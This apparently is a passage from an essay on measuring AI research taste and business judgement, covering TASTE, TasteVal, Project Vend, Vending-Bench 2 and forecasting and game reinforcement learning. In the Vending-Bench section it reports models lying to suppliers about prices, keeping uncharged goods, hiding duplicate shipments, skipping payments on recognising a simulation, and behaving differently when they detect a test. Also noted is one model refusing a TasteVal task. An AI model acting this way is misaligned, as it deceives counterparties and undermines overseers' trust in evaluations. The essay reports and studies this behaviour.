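| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 18 |

Discussion did not help overall, but it seems to have helped researchers who were confident afterwards. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the gain probably came from what they told each other. Baig and colleagues had a model classify 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. Closer reading can't settle the 23% in which the two had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility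 differently.

The benchmark therefore keeps only clear preferences, in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and scored two proposals at least two points apart. Too few pairs from the same question met this standard, so the test also compares proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, 74 of them from different questions. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human performance.

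That estimate is rough. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the comparison combined scores from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It was about 70% after removing every pair that included one of the four most frequent proposals. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test depends heavily on that person's taste.

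Noisy answers limit even an ideal judge's score. If every researcher picks the generally preferred proposal with the same probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 77% when q is about 87%, so a model that always picked the generally preferred proposal would score about 87%.

### How far 60% is from guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%.

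A model that guessed would get half of the 92 pairs right on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5's 60%, which is 55 pairs, is therefore 1.9 standard errors above chance. One guessing model would do at least this well about 4% of the time. But if 19 models all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 55 pairs is 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or roughly one in two. Real models make similar mistakes, which lowers this figure somewhat. On the other hand, the pairs share proposals, so one odd opinion can affect up to ten of them, and the true margin of error is wider than 5.2 points.

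Other results make it more likely that Fable 5 has some ability to judge proposals. As it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% on the harder task of scoring proposals one at a time. When it could see the questions, it got 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions right, more than three standard errors above chance.

On the 18 pairs from the same question, however, Fable 5 scored only 31%. Everyone was told to judge the proposals themselves, not how well they answered the question, but 42% of the models' explanations for these pairs relied mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on the 18 pairs by 17 points. It also lowered Fable 5's score on the other pairs from 69% to 61%, so the 69% probably overstates how well it judges proposals.

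Some models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on TASTE, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. If progress on checkable tasks had greatly improved research judgement, models this strong should have done better than guessing.

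### What models and researchers value

Models may fail on TASTE because they can't recognise the qualities researchers care about, or because they give those qualities too little weight. To examine this, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was more novel.

The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings hardly predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51), but had little correlation with the models' own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12).

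So the models could often tell which proposal was more novel but didn't favour it. This difference in priorities may be easier to correct with training than missing knowledge. But nobody carried out the proposals, so it's unclear whether the models or the researchers had better priorities. If the researchers overvalue novelty, a model could lose a point for choosing the more useful project.

Examples of the researchers' past ratings did not reliably teach models the researchers' taste. With the examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about individuals, such as one researcher marking down projects that use a lot of synthetic data. Such a rule may predict that person's scores, but it is little help in judging which research is worth doing.

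A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A real funding decision might involve reading related papers and running a small pilot study.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran an informal trial in a real selection meeting. They picked two of 40 model-written proposals and entered them in the first round for the January fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. A model can evidently produce a proposal that experts place in the middle of a strong field, but here people had first chosen which of its ideas to submit.

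### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its test measures only the last two. Each of its eight tasks specifies a problem in AI development and a score to improve.

The tasks are secret so that models can't train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they did not use. The researcher is given about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how much Chinese to discard and how often to repeat the Zulu.

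The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment. A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of computing time on one H100 graphics processor, or after 120 hours in total. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run.

Keeping the coding agent fixed is meant to separate research taste from programming skill. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, it achieved almost the same result, so using a separate coding agent does not seem to limit models' performance.

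Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had experience related to their task. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

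### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure compares how much computing time a model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach score s / model's GPU hours to reach score s

Here s is the lower of their two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, while a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Then s is 1.0, and the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.6 after 4 hours, its multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1.

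Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and combined the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a 2 and a 0.5 cancel out. For models far from the experts' level, they first compared each one with a reference model nearer its level and then converted the result. The table also gives the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

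| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

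Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. Its interval is entirely above 1, so its lead probably isn't due to chance. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused, and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

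Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend than about any one model. Before December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The recent pace is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's impression that taste improves slowly, unless he mostly meant the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding what to work on.

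### Why final scores did not accelerate

The final scores show no clear acceleration. From 2023 to 2026, they doubled about every 14.6 months. An apparent change of pace in December 2025 was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though it may be real.

Diminishing returns are a likely reason for the difference between the two measures. Early in a project, easy improvements are available, so a little more efficiency raises the score a lot, but later gains take much more work. Suppose that near the expert's level, every doubling of computing time raises the score by 10%. A model eight times as efficient as the expert, which is three doublings, would then finish at 1.33, only a third above the expert's score.

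The results in the table fit this account. GPT-5.2's multiplier was 2.3 times that of Opus 4.5, and its final score was 1.9 times as high. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 1.8 times that of Opus 5, but its final score was only 3% higher. The two measures are therefore useful for different purposes. A laboratory that is short of graphics processors would benefit greatly from a multiplier of 2.3, but someone who only wants the best solution after 40 hours would get one about 14% better than the best expert's.

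The models also reached these scores without original ideas. Fable 5 classified 540 of the models' official submissions by comparing them with the published literature. Some tuned an existing recipe, some combined known components and a few modified a known component, but none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and about 72% combined known components, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. TasteVal may therefore reward careful optimisation more than the originality that TASTE's researchers seemed to value.

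The experts still worked better in some respects. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less basis for telling a real gain from luck.

### Agreement with opinion and results in practice

Seven models took both tests. (Opus 4.5 had different limits on its reasoning in the two.)

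| Model | TASTE | TasteVal compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 1.29 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose more than tenfold, while the TASTE score stayed close to 50%. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.07. A moderate relationship is still possible because TASTE is noisy and the sample is small, but a large improvement in designing experiments did not bring a comparable improvement in agreeing with researchers about proposals.

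The most obvious difference between the tests is feedback. On TASTE, a model has to choose before anyone has run an experiment, while on TasteVal it sees a score after each submission and can abandon a bad idea. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify, and scoring usually takes under ten minutes.

They also tested the models without this feedback on four tasks, telling them that a hidden score existed but withholding the scoring method and the validation data and results. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score as they worked. Still, a loss of about half is consistent with models depending on checking their work as they go, as Greenblatt argues they do in software.

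Another experiment suggests that the models' ability to predict results is limited even on these tasks. Models saw the earlier results of a run and a description of the next experiment, and had to predict that experiment's score. Their error has fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, but it is still only about halfway between the error from assuming the score won't change and the minimum that random variation allows. A model can make up for poor predictions by running the experiment in TasteVal, but not in TASTE.

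The tests also differ in subject, since TASTE covers AI safety and TasteVal covers general AI development. But agents have done well in safety research when their results could be scored. In August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in models, such as deception. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The methods were compared on benchmarks, so the agents did not have to share the researchers' taste. Models can therefore do useful safety research even if they cannot predict which proposals safety researchers will prefer.

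In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the blogger frmsaul (2026) concludes from this division that developers can delegate tasks with a numerical score to AI, even to models they don't fully trust, while people decide which numbers are worth improving and whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. *TasteVal* measures progress on the delegated part, but it can't show whether a model would have chosen a sensible problem itself.

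*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with a leading political scientist's published research. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This matches the contrast between TasteVal and TASTE, and here both tasks belong to the same subject. However, a question's quality is again partly a matter of opinion.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature in four fields as it stood in 2025. It then compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched researchers in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. One reason may be that a broad trend is easy to extrapolate but can be pursued in many reasonable ways. A good proposal also scores badly if nobody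 published anything like it.

Judging proposals by whether they work would be more informative. A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a 2025 post about an earlier test based on papers' citation rates, suggested a way to do this. The reader's example was a published defence against attacks on image classifiers. A later paper described an attack that defeated this defence. A model whose training data ended between the two papers could propose its own attack, and an evaluator could compare it with the one that succeeded. But a proposal that differed from the published attack might also have worked, and only an experiment would show whether it did.

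### Training on past decisions

If models lack this kind of judgement, developers could try to train it directly. The multiple-choice method that Zhang and colleagues used for writing would work with research proposals too, with researchers' preferences as the answer key.

It is hard to collect enough preferences. TASTE scheduled about half an hour per researcher for each set of three proposals, including the discussion. With four researchers and 45 sets, that comes to about 90 hours of expert time for 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. By contrast, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on many thousands of questions, and a program scored each answer in moments.

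Academic journals' publication decisions are a large record of such judgements. Management researchers fine-tuned language models on these decisions and had the models sort new research pitches into four levels of quality. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for panels of experts. Guessing would score 25% here and 50% on TASTE, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared.

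The result suggests that a model can learn a form of research judgement from examples, and that weak scores on TASTE need not reflect a permanent limit. But the model was both trained and tested on predicting where research had been published. Journals' decisions depend on fashion, the author's choice of topic and what reviewers already believe, as well as quality. A model that learns from those decisions will learn these preferences along with any ability to recognise good work, much as a reward model learns what raters like.

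The model trained on the decisions themselves, so its success isn't transfer from checkable tasks. TasteVal comes closer to testing transfer, because Jaffe and Sherburn think experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without developers training for it. Even so, this would be transfer to new tasks that a program can score.

Developers could also use tasks like TasteVal's to provide verifiable rewards, but the feedback would be slow and expensive. At $2.50 an hour, a 40-hour run costs $100 in computing time, excluding the models that plan and carry out the experiments. GRPO with 16 attempts per question, as DeepSeek used it, would need $1,600 of computing time for a single task. Shorter tasks would cost less but give a model less practice in deciding when to abandon an idea, which is a large part of designing experiments well.

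## Business and games: whether strategy carries over

A business strategy can be measured by how much money the business makes. Checking it is slow because the money may come months after the decisions that produced it, and the amount also depends on luck, customers and competitors. Even so, experts have less room to disagree afterwards about a business strategy than about a research proposal.

### A shop in an office

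For about a month in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude chose the products, set the prices, ordered stock and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, did the physical work and acted as the wholesaler. Claude had to make a profit and avoid running out of money.

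Claude lost money. Its largest loss came when it bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which employees had started requesting as a joke, and offered them for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices without checking its costs. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell for $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from a fridge next to it, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

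Customers also talked Claude into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claude did some of the work competently. It quickly found suppliers for unusual products, refused orders for harmful items and took up a customer's suggestion to sell specialised goods by pre-order. It could have avoided several of its worst mistakes without any deep strategy, just by comparing cost with price. Claude could certainly do that arithmetic, but this did not ensure that it would do it before agreeing to a sale.

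Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the transfer was unwanted, because a habit that earns good ratings in conversation cost money in the shop.

### A better model with better tools

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better and had expanded to New York and London. The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks in which the shop lost money had largely disappeared, although it still could not reliably profit even on its most popular items.

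Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but had not trained either one to run a shop. It had also changed much else:

| Change | What it did |
|---|---|
| Inventory system | Showed Claude what it had paid for each item |
| Web browser | Let it check prices and delivery times and compare suppliers |
| Customer records, reminders and payment links | Helped it track orders and collect money before buying stock |
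| Required procedure | Made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product |
| A second agent as chief executive | Set targets and approved financial decisions |
| A third agent for merchandise | Designed and ordered clothing and other branded goods |

Anthropic considers the required procedure one of the most effective changes. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. The procedure made Claude do a check it could already do, so this part of the improvement doesn't require better business judgement.

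The chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive.

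Many of the employees who were customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. A fair comparison would have required running the old and new models with both sets of tools, during the same weeks and with similar customers. Without that, we can't tell how much of the profit came from Sonnet 4.5.

Even with the new tools, the agents could be fooled. They were preparing to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claude tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the agent, which began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was financially ruined.

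### A simulated year

A simulation lets researchers change the model while keeping everything else the same. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

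One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model has to keep track of its plans for much longer than in most tests. The table lists some scores known by mid-November 2026.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
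| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Newer models have generally earned more under the same rules. GPT-6 Sol made one and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Andon Labs found that the best score among leading Western models had been rising by about $822 a month. So the model itself matters, which *Project Vend* could not establish. Models could still improve a lot, since one estimate is that a good strategy would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or more than $62,000.

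The scores don't show where the improvement came from. Models could have earned higher balances by applying skills learned from mathematics and code, or because companies had trained them on similar simulations.

### Why a leading model came twelfth

Claude Fable 5.2 shares the record on Epoch's index of general capabilities but came only 12th here. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at designing experiments in TasteVal, earned less than the older Opus 5. The gap between the two Opus models may be due to chance, as it is smaller than the $2,094 margin of error Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. The gap of almost $5,900 between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is harder to attribute to chance.

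The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' explanation for Fable 5.2's poor result. The model correctly identified the task as a test and recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly, paying 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble recalling earlier events. Andon Labs considers the model's reluctance to take risks only part of the reason for the result.

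Some of this suspicion was justified, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. But real shopkeepers should prepare for those too, and they can do so without giving up bulk discounts.

Recognising a test can also make a model less careful. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Skipping the payment would raise its balance, whereas Fable 5.2's caution probably lowered its balance, so recognising a test could raise or lower a model's score.

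Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of being tested is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the models' behaviour. Since Opus 5.5 had the lower rate but earned slightly less than Fable 5.2, awareness alone can't explain the ranking.

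Andon Labs had seen a similar reversal before. According to AI Engineer, Opus 4.8 and the first Fable both did worse than Opus 4.7, and the team at first suspected a fault in the benchmark. General ability evidently helps a model run a business, but a model can improve on most other tests and still get worse at this one.

### What a profit reward would teach

A bank balance is easy to turn into a reward for RL, but a model can also easily raise it in ways that a business owner would not want. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and then told another that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

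Training on the final balance would reinforce whatever happened in the profitable runs, including the lies. But a high score didn't require lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it earned more than all three of these models. A developer could subtract a penalty for each lie, but would first need a way to detect lies. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so detection requires reading the model's notes and reasoning as well as its accounts.

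A profit reward can also discourage useful attempts, as a more recent experiment with real money illustrates. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, payment systems and websites, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses launched on November 30, 2026. The table adds up the results for each business listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

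| Model | Average result per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | 1 |

All 15 model-run businesses finished with less than the $1,000 they started with, including the one that ranked first, which had sold nothing.

Suppose a developer used these results as rewards and subtracted the average of −$183, as in GRPO. Exhibit Volume, a business that made no sales and lost $18, would get an advantage of +165. Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, would get +6. Training would then favour doing very little. Santa Picked Up might have become profitable within a few months, but its reward would be based on its results after 77 hours. Longer experiments would give more accurate scores, but far fewer of them in the same amount of time.

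### Delay and luck

Even an accurate and complete measure of profit gives a model little information per attempt. In Vending-Bench 2, a single number scores a run of thousands of messages. GRPO assigns the same advantage to everything the model wrote during a run. If a model negotiates an excellent contract in March and loses its savings on a bad purchase in November, training makes both the negotiation and the purchase less likely. Over many runs such errors tend to cancel out, because good contracts appear more often in profitable years.

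Many runs are expensive, however. One year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees, so a group of 16 attempts would cost about $1,660 at those prices. One year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810, so the same group would cost almost $13,000.

Luck increases the number of runs needed. Suppose plan A earns Δ dollars a year more than plan B on average, and luck changes the result of either plan with a standard deviation of σ. To make the difference between their averages twice its standard error, a researcher has to run each plan

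n = 8 (σ / Δ)²

times. If A is better by $1,000 and luck has a standard deviation of $3,000, that comes to 72 runs of each plan. With a single run of each, and luck that follows a normal distribution, the worse plan would come out ahead about 41% of the time.

Comparing attempts within a group removes the effect of luck that they share. If a hot summer adds $2,000 to the income of every vending machine, subtracting the group average removes that $2,000. Luck that affects only one attempt, such as a supplier closing, remains.

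By the time a real business decision produces a result, the developer may have replaced the model and the market may have changed, so the result could be a poor guide to what would work now. Simulation avoids the wait, but the model then learns from simulated customers and suppliers, whose behavior may differ from that of real ones.

### Forecasts scored by what happened

Forecasting is a way to practise judgement about the future with many small outcomes instead of one large one. The usual score for a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o:

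Brier score = (p − o)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that a company will open a new factory this year. If the factory opens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30, where lower is better. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would lack this property, because it would be the same for forecasts of 51% and 99%.

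The outcome of one question can still reward the wrong forecast. The next table shows four attempts at the factory question. Each attempt's reward is 1 minus its Brier score, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average reward.

| Forecast | Advantage if the factory opens | Advantage if it does not | Average, if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |
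| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |

On any single question, the most extreme forecast on the side that turns out right scores best. The 70% forecast scores best only over many questions. By the same standard of two standard errors, it takes about 84 questions of this kind to distinguish a forecaster who always correctly says 70% from one who always says 90%.

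Developers can avoid the wait by using questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated by a model. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have made small differences between forecasts count as much as large ones.

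The researchers averaged seven of the trained model's forecasts for each new question. These averages had a Brier score of 0.193, about as good as that of OpenAI's much larger o1. The trained model's probabilities also matched the actual frequencies of events more closely than o1's did, and it made $127 in simulated betting, compared with $92 for o1. So models can learn from noisy outcomes through RL when there are enough of them. But the new questions resembled the training questions, and a bettor does not have to decide what to do about an event or deal with the consequences.

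There is some evidence that part of the gain carries over to tasks other than forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions drawn from news reports, which it had to answer in its own words. Its confidence came to match its accuracy more closely on standard benchmarks as well as on forecasts. Knowing how far to trust an estimate would help with almost any plan. But those benchmarks have answer keys, and the result doesn't show that the model would choose better plans.

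### From simple games to mathematics

Games provide a definite winner within minutes. *SPIRAL* (2025) tested whether practising strategy in games improves reasoning elsewhere, the opposite of the transfer that business needs. Copies of a model played each other at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and RL rewarded the winner. As the model improved, so did its opponent. As in SpyRL, the training subtracted each role's average reward, since moving first can be an advantage.

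Kuhn poker has only three cards. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card. If the opponent bets another chip, the pot holds three, and the player has to put in one more to see who wins. With the middle card, the player wins only if the opponent is bluffing. If the chance of a bluff is p, doing so gains 3p − (1 − p) chips on average, so it is worthwhile when p is more than 1/4. The calculation is simple, but the player has to estimate p from how the opponent behaves.

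Training on this game alone improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although the game included no mathematics problems. Training the model to imitate expert players in 25,000 games helped less. The researchers attribute the transfer to habits such as considering cases one by one and calculating expected values.

As in earlier experiments with Qwen base models, much of the gain may come from learning to answer properly, or from how easily these models improve at mathematics. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason gained only 2.0% on average. A revised version of the study extended the tests to four models from the Qwen and Llama families, some already trained to follow instructions, and found improvements of up to 10%. The gain is therefore less likely to be a peculiarity of one Qwen model. However, all these tests have answers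 that a program can check, so the study measures transfer to new subjects, not to open-ended work.

It also leaves open whether poker helps with business. Kuhn poker has fixed rules, two players and a few possible moves, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a real negotiation, both sides can profit from a deal, and they may have to work together again.

### Strategy inside an organisation

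The business experiments come closer, but people had already made most of the strategic choices for the models. Anthropic decided to open a shop, where to put it and who its customers would be. Vending-Bench 2 fixes the type of business, the location and the goal. *Make Me a Million-Bench* let the models choose their business, but gave them barely three days to find out whether they had chosen well.

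Managers in a large organisation also have to persuade colleagues, decide which of several goals matters most and commit money they can't recover. Their competitors respond over years. Managers see only one version of events, so nobody learns how the company would have done if it had stayed out of a new market.

A retail chain could test part of this by randomly assigning some branches to follow a model's plans and others to follow their managers' plans, then comparing profits, staff turnover and repeat customers after a year. With a hundred branches, much of the luck would average out. This would show whether the model is good at running shops. The chain could not test whether opening more shops was a good idea in the same way, because its one head office makes that decision for the whole chain.
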